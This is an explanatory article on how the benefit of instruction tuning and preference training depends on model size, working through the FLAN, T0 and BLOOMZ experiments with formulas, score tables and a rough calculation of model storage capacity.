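# How the gains from instruction tuning and preference training depend on model size

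## Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

Developers build a chatbot by training a language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, then training it further on a much smaller set of examples or human judgements so that it behaves like an assistant. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, 2021) found that tuning on instructions helped large models but hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Parameters are a model's adjustable weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) also found that small models lost capability from the further training and large ones gained. Other experiments have since found that small models gained too, sometimes more than large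 ones.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model has had only the first stage of training. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This training does not specifically teach the model to carry out instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", a sensible guess if the text comes from a quiz. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, describes the same behavior in GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter base model. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce theories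 of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page might.

A model that gives a bad answer of this kind may still have the relevant knowledge. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the 2009 calendar. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

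OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as a way to unlock capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argues that tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. Lambert holds a similar view, which he calls the elicitation theory. As evidence he cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases, although its developers left most of pretraining unchanged. He limits the theory to light tuning and expects it to fail for the most advanced models, whose developers now devote a growing share of their computation to the later stages.

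The idea that tuning brings out abilities the base model already has is not enough to predict which model sizes should gain most. A large base model has more abilities to bring out, but it may also show more of them before tuning if given a decent prompt.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on instructions paired with good answers. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the same as in the first stage except that trainers usually count only the tokens of the answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, use a loss of this form:

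$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to an answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $t_j$ for the token in position $j$, and $t_{<j}$ for the tokens before it. In the France example, the model's input still includes the question, but the question's tokens add nothing to the loss. Training raises the probability of "The capital of France is Paris." and of the marker that ends the answer, so the model learns to stop as well as to reply.

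The formula does not specify where the answers come from, and practice varies a great deal. Wei and colleagues rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and had contractors write answers for InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3. Lambert suggests around a million prompts for a model that will go through further training stages, and reports that large sets of machine-written answers now work best on most tasks.

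The choice of tuning data can matter as much as the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tuned one 13B model (13 billion parameters) from Meta's LLaMA family on several datasets and tested it on grade-school mathematics. The base model scored 14.5, and the tuned versions scored from 4.0 to 40.5. A comparison of model sizes is therefore not very informative unless the tuning data stay the same.

### Preference training

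Instruction tuning needs a person or another model to write the answers. Preference training learns from judgements of which of two answers is better, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these are often easier to collect. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn and pick the more helpful one. In separate conversations meant to expose bad behaviour, the workers picked the more harmful one. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

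The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. This is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

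$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the judged pairs, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the answer that people chose. This raises that answer's score relative to the other answer's.

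The language model, which in this stage goes by the name of policy, then writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The full objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

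In this expression $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from the starting model can get high scores for text that nobody would like. Second, the penalty keeps the answers varied, because without it the policy might produce only a few high-scoring ones.

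Training methods can differ considerably between projects that report using "RLHF". Ouyang and colleagues began reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model, so the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 reflects both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues did not first train on written demonstrations. They started from models trained to act as though a prompt describing a helpful assistant were always present, and they set the weight of the drift penalty at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

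Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio in the starting model.

Some answers can be checked without human judgment. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method the dominant approach for large reasoning models.

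### The gain, and three claims about it

Take a test scored from 0 to 100, and a model of size $N$ before and after tuning. The gain is

$$G(N) = S_{\text{tuned}}(N) - S_{\text{base}}(N)$$

and it can be negative. A capability loss that comes with training a model to be helpful and harmless goes by the name of "alignment tax", and Bai and colleagues call the opposite an "alignment bonus".

Plain points can mislead when the base scores lie far apart, because a model that starts at 90 has at most 10 points to win. An alternative is the share of the base model's errors that tuning removed:

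$$\frac{G(N)}{100 - S_{\text{base}}(N)}$$

Points gained and the share of errors removed can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA models on their final data mixture, the 7B model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 10 to 25 and the 65B model's rose from 50 to 59. The small model gained more points, 15 against 9, but tuning removed about the same share of errors from each, 17% for the 7B model and 18% for the 65B. The share is unstable when the base score is close to 100, and a negative value means only that tuning added errors.

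Either measure needs a score for the base model, which is sometimes missing. Wang and colleagues also compared their tuned models on open-ended requests, but left out the untuned LLaMA models because they hardly follow instructions. Those results can be used to rank the tuned models, but not to measure how much each improved over its base model.

With this notation it is easier to keep apart three claims that people often run together:

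- The gain changes sign with size. $G(N)$ is negative for small models and positive for large ones, as the early reports from Google and Anthropic had it.
- The gain grows with size, so that $G(N_2) > G(N_1)$ whenever $N_2 > N_1$. This can be true even if every model gains.
- The tuned large model is better than the tuned small one, so that $S_{\text{tuned}}(N_2) > S_{\text{tuned}}(N_1)$.

The claim about final scores is usually true, and it is weak evidence about gains, because the large model normally started ahead. The lead of the tuned large model splits into two parts:

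$$S_{\text{tuned}}(N_2) - S_{\text{tuned}}(N_1) = \big[S_{\text{base}}(N_2) - S_{\text{base}}(N_1)\big] + \big[G(N_2) - G(N_1)\big]$$

In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, tuning narrowed the gap between a 65B and a 7B model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The base models were 27.2 points apart. Tuning added 13.3 points to the small model and 0.5 to the large one, which brought them to 44.8 and 59.2, a gap of 14.4 points. Someone who looked only at the tuned models could easily credit tuning for the large model's lead. A reader could make the same mistake with the statement in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), that larger models tuned on more diverse tasks perform significantly better on new ones. That statement is about final scores, and it is consistent with a gain from tuning that shrinks with size as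 well as one that grows.

### Held-out tasks, and tests with and without examples

A model may score well after tuning only because the tuning data contained the same kind of question. To find out whether it has learned to follow instructions in general, researchers test it on held-out tasks, which are kinds of task they left out of the tuning data. The test is stricter when they define a kind of task more broadly. Some earlier work left out only the test dataset. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test a model on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they left every entailment dataset out of the tuning data, and the paraphrase datasets too because the tasks are so similar. They therefore had to tune a separate model for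 each cluster they wanted to test.

Results also depend on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot tests, where the model sees only an instruction, from few-shot tests, where the prompt also contains worked examples. That paper typically used 10 to 100 examples, while later work often uses fewer than ten. Examples especially help a base model because they turn the task into a pattern to continue. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and entailment, and suggest that a question without examples may look too unlike the text the model was trained on.

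The size of a gain, and even its sign, can depend on how the researcher prompted the base model. For example, a hypothetical base model scores 40 on a test zero-shot and 62 with five worked examples in the prompt. After instruction tuning, it scores 55 zero-shot, which is 15 points above the zero-shot baseline but 7 below the few-shot baseline.

Both numbers are correct. The first is the one that matters to someone who asks questions without giving examples. The second suggests that much of the improvement came from learning the format, which five examples in the prompt could have taught without any training. It does not prove that the model lost ability, because the tuned model was tested without examples. Testing for a loss would require giving it the same five.

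In real results, the advantage of tuned models also shrinks when the base model gets a few-shot prompt, though less dramatically. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt only 71% of the time. Anthropic's tuned 13B and 52B models beat their base versions zero-shot but only matched them few-shot.

The choice of baseline may also affect how the gain from tuning appears to change with model size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, GPT-3's few-shot scores rose faster with size than its zero-shot scores. If that holds for other model families, the same tuned models could show a gain that grows with size against a zero-shot baseline but shrinks against a few-shot one.

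## FLAN, 2021: instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters and fewer

Wei and colleagues at Google tuned LaMDA-PT, the company's 137B-parameter base model, on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN (Finetuned Language Net). After measuring FLAN's performance on held-out tasks, they repeated the tuning on four smaller models to test whether the benefit depended on size.

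### The tuning recipe

LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model, so it processes text only from left to right, as GPT-3 does. Its pretraining text came from web pages (some containing computer code), dialogue and Wikipedia, and about 90% of it was in English. For instruction tuning, each example from the 62 datasets was formatted with a template picked at random from the ten for its dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a negative film review instead of whether a given review was negative. If a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt also listed them.

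The datasets ranged from 250 examples to more than ten million. The researchers took at most 30,000 from each, and sampled from dataset $i$, which has $n_i$ examples, with probability

$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, 3000)}$$

Under this rule a dataset of 30,000 examples counts no more than one of 3,000, and 12 times as much as one of 250. All the models had the same training: 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. (The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters.)

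### Gains at 137B

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, according to Bosma and Wei's blog post *Introducing FLAN* (2021). Those two models differ in more than tuning, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative. The table below averages the FLAN paper's scores over 13 datasets from the three clusters later used in the size test: inference (the entailment tasks), closed-book question answering (questions about the world, answered without a passage) and commonsense reasoning.

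| Kind of task | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (5 datasets) | 47.0 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| Closed-book questions (4) | 35.0 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| Commonsense (4) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 80.8 |

The gain on closed-book questions depends heavily on the baseline: 18.7 points if neither model gets examples and 5.3 if both do. On TriviaQA, the base model scored 18.4 without examples and 55.1 with them, while FLAN scored 55.0 without them. Tuning evidently helped there mostly by drawing out answers the base model could already give. The gain on inference looks more substantial, because examples did not help the base model on those tasks.

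Nearly all of the commonsense gain comes from one dataset, StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story. Scores on the other three datasets changed by less than a point. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to completing a sentence or passage, and on ReCoRD, another of the seven, its score fell from 87.8 to 67.8. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions add little when the task is already to continue a text. One of the three clusters in the size test consists mostly of tasks like these.

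### The size test

The five models had 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. Wei and colleagues held out the inference, closed-book and commonsense clusters and tuned each model on seven others: reading comprehension, sentiment, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), translation, summarisation, turning structured data into text, and a miscellaneous group. They also dropped two clusters that were too similar to the held-out ones, leaving about 40 datasets for tuning.

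Every model improved by a large margin on the tasks in the tuning data. On the held-out tasks, the 68B and 137B models improved substantially, but the 422M, 2B and 8B models did worse than before tuning. Wei and colleagues plot the averages without printing their values, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

The small models improved on familiar tasks, so a failure to learn from the tuning data doesn't explain why they became worse at others.

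Instruction tuning hurt the 8B model and helped the 68B model, but the experiment included no sizes in between. The change from harm to benefit could therefore come anywhere in that range, and it could be gradual or sudden.

### Do 40 tasks fill a small model?

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, which makes it worse at new tasks. A large model would have capacity left over and would also learn from the tuning how to follow instructions in general. Bosma and Wei say more loosely that small models might not have enough parameters to perform many tasks. They present both explanations as possibilities and report no test of either.

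If "capacity" means storage, comparing the information in the tuning data with the amount a model can store gives a rough check. The following calculation is not in the paper.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated storage by training hundreds of GPT-style models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. For the storage estimate they used strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no patterns, so the only way to predict them better than chance is to memorise them. For a dataset $x$ of $n$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$, the amount memorised is

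$$\text{bits stored} = n \log_2 V + \log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the dataset. A model that guesses at chance has $p_\theta(x) = V^{-n}$ and has stored nothing. A model that predicts every token with certainty has stored all $n \log_2 V$ bits. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead and got 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as the range of published estimates.

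The tuning run processed $30{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \approx 246$ million tokens. LaMDA-PT has a vocabulary of 32,000, so each token carries at most $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits of information, and the whole run carried at most 3.7 billion bits. The true figure is far lower, because this upper limit includes the prompts along with the answers, counts repeated examples as new, and treats ordinary language as random.

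A more realistic figure is about 0.2 billion bits, if a fifth of the tokens belonged to answers (the length limits were 1,024 tokens for a prompt and 256 for an answer) and each answer token carried 4 bits that the base model could not already predict. The one-fifth share and the 4 bits are both guesses, probably too high for many datasets. For example, a label that is either "positive" or "negative" carries at most one bit, so 30,000 such examples carry at most 30,000 bits.

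| Model | Storage, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | Share needed for the ceiling of 3.7 billion bits | Share needed for 0.2 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 422M | 0.8 to 1.5 billion bits | 240% to 440% | 13% to 23% |
| 2B | 4.0 to 7.2 billion bits | 51% to 92% | 3% to 5% |
| 8B | 16 to 29 billion bits | 13% to 23% | about 1% |

Even the ceiling takes up less than a quarter of the 8B model's storage, so it seems very unlikely that this model got worse because it literally ran out of room. For the 422M model, the ceiling exceeds the storage, so the argument is weaker and depends on the guessed figures.

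Pretraining text contains far more information than any of these models could memorise, so their storage was presumably full before tuning began, and anything new had to replace something old. Even then, if each new bit replaced one old bit, the 8B model would have lost about 1% of what it had stored, or at most 23%. In actual training, a change that stores very little can still disrupt a lot, but that problem is forgetting, which a later section covers, rather than a shortage of space.

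The estimates also come from models trained from scratch, while FLAN's tuning began with pretrained ones. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and the true capacity may be higher. But when the researchers trained an adapter for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on their largest dataset, they detected no memorised sequences after 16,000 steps. A short training run may leave much of the available storage unused.

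Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives more direct evidence about how much capacity instruction tuning needs. It compares adapters with full tuning on several datasets, including the Tulu 3 instruction data. Large adapters reduced the loss about as well as full tuning did, and small ones fell behind once they seemed to run out of capacity. For an 8B Llama model, an adapter near the top of the range of sizes tested (rank 256, on every layer) has about 0.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the model's total. So a small fraction of an 8B model's parameter count appears to be enough to learn a modern instruction dataset. The experiment measured loss, not performance on held-out tasks, so it is evidence only about storage.

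### A broader sense of capacity

The explanation may still be right if capacity means the ability to learn one general rule instead of many narrow ones. Suppose the tuning data contain film reviews, each followed by a question and the options "positive" and "negative". A model could learn the narrow rule of picking one of those two words whenever the prompt looks like a review. Or it could learn the general rule of choosing the option that answers the question. Both rules give the right answers during tuning, but only the general one helps with an entailment question. Narrow rules could even hurt performance on a new task if the model treats it as the familiar task it most resembles.

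FLAN made this sort of mistake even at 137 billion parameters. Its tuning tasks included translation, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

If small models mostly learn narrow rules, they should improve on familiar tasks and get worse on new ones, which is what happened. The storage calculation is consistent with this explanation, because a general rule might take few bits to store and still need mechanisms that a small model lacks. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. Perhaps the 68B model had learned during pretraining most of what it takes to interpret an instruction, while the 8B model would have had to learn it from 40 datasets. This is speculation, though, and it does not predict the size at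 which instruction tuning should start to help on new tasks.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the 137B model did learn something general. Wei and colleagues tuned a version on inputs and outputs without instructions, then tested it with instructions. It averaged 37.3 over four kinds of held-out task, against 55.2 for the normal FLAN. A version tuned with the task and dataset names in place of instructions averaged 46.6. The wording of the instructions clearly affected the 137B model's performance. The paper does not include the same comparison for the 8B model, which would show whether it had also learned to use instructions.

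The two senses of capacity also imply different effects from changing the number of tuning tasks. If the problem is storage, a small model tuned on ten tasks should lose less performance than one tuned on 40, but if the problem is narrow rules, it should lose more, because such rules are more likely to work on a small set of tasks. Wei and colleagues varied the number of task clusters from one to seven and found that held-out scores rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis. They reported no breakdown of these results by model size, so the results don't show which explanation is right for small models.

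### What the design leaves open

All five models come from one family, but they differ in more than size. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the 8.6B LaMDA model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69B model on 292 billion and the 137B model on 674 billion. These appear to be the models that the FLAN paper lists as 8B, 68B and 137B. The two larger models were therefore trained on roughly two and five times as much text as the 8B model, which may explain some of the difference in gains.

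The same list includes a 29B LaMDA model trained on 132 billion tokens, as many as the 8.6B model. Instruction-tuning it would have filled part of the gap between 8B and 68B and shown the effect of extra parameters with the amount of training text held fixed.

The paper also states only one tuning setup. A learning rate or number of steps that suits a 137B model may be a poor choice for one with 422M, and without trying others it is hard to tell whether small models lose from instruction tuning in general or from this particular version of it. (A later section looks at how much such settings matter.)

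The base and tuned models also answered different prompts. Because base models respond poorly to plain instructions, Wei and colleagues tested them with prompts designed for GPT-3, which look like text to be continued, and gave instructions only to the tuned models. This was a sensible way to get the best results from the base models, but it makes it hard to tell why a tuned model scored lower. A tuned 8B model might still have been able to judge entailment but failed to recognize from an unfamiliar instruction that this was the task. Testing the tuned models on the GPT-3 prompts as well would have helped distinguish a lost ability from a misunderstood instruction.

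Finally, the size test used a single choice of held-out clusters. The base models' zero-shot scores on reading comprehension and sentiment fell as size increased, and GPT-3 behaved similarly on two reading comprehension datasets. Wei and colleagues write that they would ideally have repeated the experiment with other clusters held out, which would probably have smoothed out this oddity. The reading comprehension and sentiment clusters were in the tuning data, so the oddity does not directly affect the held-out result. But similar irregularities in the base scores on the held-out tasks would distort the measured gains.

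### From one experiment to an "emergent ability"

The result became widely known as an example of emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They extend the term to techniques that have no benefit, or do harm, until a model is large enough. Their table of examples includes instruction following through finetuning, citing FLAN as the source and 68B parameters as the scale at which it emerges. 68B is only the smallest size that gained in the FLAN experiment, but readers of the table could easily take it for a measurement of where the change happens. Jason Wei and Maarten Bosma worked on both the FLAN paper and the emergence paper. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) later listed instruction following among three typical emergent abilities.

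Wei, Tay and colleagues qualify their table in the discussion section of the 2022 paper. They note that T0, an 11B model of a different design (an encoder–decoder, which processes the whole prompt before it starts to write), had shown similar behaviour after tuning, and that people preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of much larger models. They conclude that scale is not the only factor, and that once researchers have found an ability in large models, they may find ways to produce it in smaller ones.

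## T0, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5: instruction tuning that helped smaller models

In October 2021, a month after the FLAN paper, the open research project BigScience published *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). It found that instruction tuning on 39 datasets helped 3B and 11B models on held-out tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues had used about as many datasets and seen an 8B model get worse. Later projects tuned models of many sizes on larger collections of tasks, and their results help to narrow down why instruction tuning hurt FLAN's small models.

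### T0 at 3 and 11 billion parameters

T0 is an instruction-tuned version of T5, an encoder–decoder model from Google. T5's pretraining hides pieces of a text and trains the model to fill them in, a method called masked language modelling. This is quite unlike answering a prompt, so Sanh and colleagues started from a version of T5 that had been trained this way on 1 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-token prediction.

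They held out four kinds of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. They tried several prompts on each dataset and reported the median score. The untuned model got the same prompts as the tuned ones.

| Test | Guessing | Untuned 11B | T0 3B | T0 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
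| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| COPA (completion) | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| CB (entailment) | 33 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| ANLI (entailment, mean of 3 datasets) | 33 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 42.2 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
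| WiC (word senses) | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 41.7 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 62.5 |

Tuning raised the 11B model's average by 19.3 points. The gain at 3B is less certain because the paper has no scores for an untuned 3B model. The untuned 11B model did barely better than guessing, and an untuned 3B model would probably have done about the same. If so, the 3B model gained roughly 8 to 10 points, about half as much as the 11B model.

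The 3B model's gain came from only five of the 11 datasets. On the other six, it was still close to guessing after tuning, while the 11B model rose above chance on all of them. So the gain seems to grow with size, as it did in the FLAN experiment, but here tuning didn't hurt the smaller model.

### Were the prompts or the model responsible?

Sanh and colleagues noticed the conflict with FLAN's 8B result and suggested two possible reasons. One was T5's encoder–decoder design and masked pretraining, which had often proved more effective than next-token prediction alone. The other was that their prompts varied more in length and style than FLAN's. In one prompt, an administrator of the question site Quora asks whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. They left a full investigation to future work.

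Another experiment in the same paper tests part of the second explanation. The researchers tuned the 11B model with different numbers of prompts per dataset. The average score on the 11 held-out datasets was:

- 43.2 with no tuning
- 57.3 with one prompt per dataset
- 60.0 with an average of 5.7 prompts
- 62.5 with an average of 8, including some that reversed the task

Training with a single prompt per dataset was enough for 14 of the 19 points gained. FLAN had ten templates per dataset, so too few prompts can't be why its 8B model got worse. The style of the prompts might still matter, because even the single prompts came from a collection whose 36 contributors were encouraged to be creative. The researchers also ran this test only at 11B, and a smaller model might depend more on prompt variety.

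T0 also counts against the idea that roughly 40 tasks use up a small model's capacity. A 3B model trained on 39 datasets still improved on new tasks. "Dataset" and "task" are loose units, but a similar amount of material seems unlikely to use up the capacity of a model more than twice that size.

However, T0's tuning data may have made its test easier. When testing entailment, Wei and colleagues left paraphrase datasets out of the tuning data, but Sanh and colleagues kept them in. Sanh's team argued that entailment works in one direction and paraphrase in both, and cited an earlier finding that training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at RTE. Their defence is reasonable, but the two projects used different standards for what counts as a new task.

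### BLOOMZ: the same idea in a decoder-only family

If small models needed an encoder–decoder design to benefit from instruction tuning, a small decoder-only model should still get worse. BigScience could test this with BLOOM, a decoder-only model with an architecture similar to GPT-3's, in six sizes from 560M to 176B parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues (2022) tuned all six in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* and called the results BLOOMZ. They extended T0's data to 46 languages and added translation and programming tasks. Each size was pretrained on around 350 billion tokens, so the larger models lacked the extra training text that the larger LaMDA models seem to have had.

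"Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning", which introduced BLOOMZ, found that tuning improved average performance on held-out tasks even at 560M parameters, and that the gap between base and tuned models widened with size. The paper plots these averages and lists scores on individual tests in its appendix. The table below shows the scores on English XWinograd, a coreference test on which guessing scores 50. Each score is the median over five prompts.

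| Size | Base | Tuned | Gain | Tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 50.62 | 50.24 | −0.38 | 3.7 billion |
| 1.1B | 51.10 | 50.15 | −0.95 | 0.5 billion |
| 1.7B | 50.67 | 52.09 | +1.42 | 8.4 billion |
| 3B | 50.97 | 54.84 | +3.87 | 8.4 billion |
| 7.1B | 50.15 | 60.09 | +9.94 | 4.2 billion |
| 176B | 50.28 | 67.87 | +17.59 | 2.1 billion |

The two smallest models scored near chance both before and after tuning, so their small negative gains are probably noise. The gain grows steadily from 1.7B parameters upwards.

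The different amounts of tuning in the last column complicate the comparison between sizes. Muennighoff and colleagues used validation scores to decide when to stop tuning each model, and the 1.1B model got about a seventeenth as much tuning as the 1.7B model. On StoryCloze, the tuned 1.1B model scored 59.0 and the tuned 1.7B model scored 79.6. The larger model's extra parameters and extra tuning may each explain some of that gap.

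### When the base model is already guessing

Every untuned model in the XWinograd table scored at chance, as did the untuned T5 on most of T0's tests, so tuning could hardly have lowered their scores. Wei and colleagues, however, gave their base models prompts designed for GPT-3. If those prompts lifted the 8B base model above chance, tuning could have lowered its score.

Changing the prompt can change a model's score considerably. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts. The one from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8, while the median for the other nine was 53.0, close to guessing. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute BLOOM's poor results to zero-shot testing with prompts not tuned for it.

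Their StoryCloze results show how much this can change the measured gain. The appendix gives both the median over the five prompts and the score for the best one:

| Model | Base, median prompt | Tuned, median prompt | Gain | Base, best prompt | Tuned, best prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 47.5 | 85.2 | +37.7 | 66.4 | 87.3 | +20.9 |
| 7.1B | 49.4 | 89.1 | +39.7 | 70.9 | 90.4 | +19.5 |

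Choosing the best prompt for each model roughly halves the gain from instruction tuning. It also changes which model gains more, although the difference between their gains is small either way. The tuned models' performance hardly depends on the prompt, so tuning helped partly by making them less sensitive to unhelpful prompts.

The gain at 3B is still too large to come only from bad prompts. The 176B base model scored 76.2 on StoryCloze with its best prompt, and the tuned 3B model beat that by 9 points with its median prompt. On XWinograd, every base model scored near chance even with the best of the five prompts. So a decoder-only model well below 8B can gain from instruction tuning on a held-out task, and the decoder-only design alone can't explain FLAN's result.

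### A programming test on which the largest model lost most

On HumanEval, which asks a model to complete a Python function from its description, the pattern was the opposite of FLAN's. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 200 answers per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ samples.

| Size | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, tuned | Gain | Pass@100, base | Pass@100, tuned | Gain |
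|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 0.82 | 2.18 | +1.36 | 5.91 | 9.00 | +3.09 |
| 1.1B | 2.48 | 2.63 | +0.15 | 9.62 | 11.68 | +2.06 |
| 1.7B | 4.03 | 4.38 | +0.35 | 12.75 | 16.09 | +3.34 |
| 3B | 6.48 | 6.29 | −0.19 | 20.43 | 19.06 | −1.37 |
| 7.1B | 7.73 | 8.06 | +0.33 | 29.47 | 27.49 | −1.98 |
| 176B | 15.52 | 12.06 | −3.46 | 55.45 | 48.44 | −7.01 |

The smallest model's pass@1 more than doubled, while the largest model's fell by more than a fifth. HumanEval is not strictly a held-out task type, because the tuning data included programming problems. A 176B version tuned on T0's English data, which contain no code, had an even lower pass@1 of 6.13.

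Muennighoff and colleagues trace the loss to the length of the answers in the tuning tasks. Most are a sentence or less, and the tuned model learned to be brief. Its programs averaged 144 characters, against 247 for the base model. They saw a similar problem in a translation test with long answers. A tuned 7.1B model scored 0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. When they prevented it from stopping before 768 tokens, it scored 9.05, so it had evidently kept some ability to translate.

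The size pattern on HumanEval fits with the near-chance baselines on the other tests. The 560M model could solve almost nothing before tuning, so its score had little room to fall when it began writing shorter programs. The 176B model's score started much higher and could fall further. This is only a plausible explanation, since the researchers didn't repeat HumanEval at each size with a minimum answer length.

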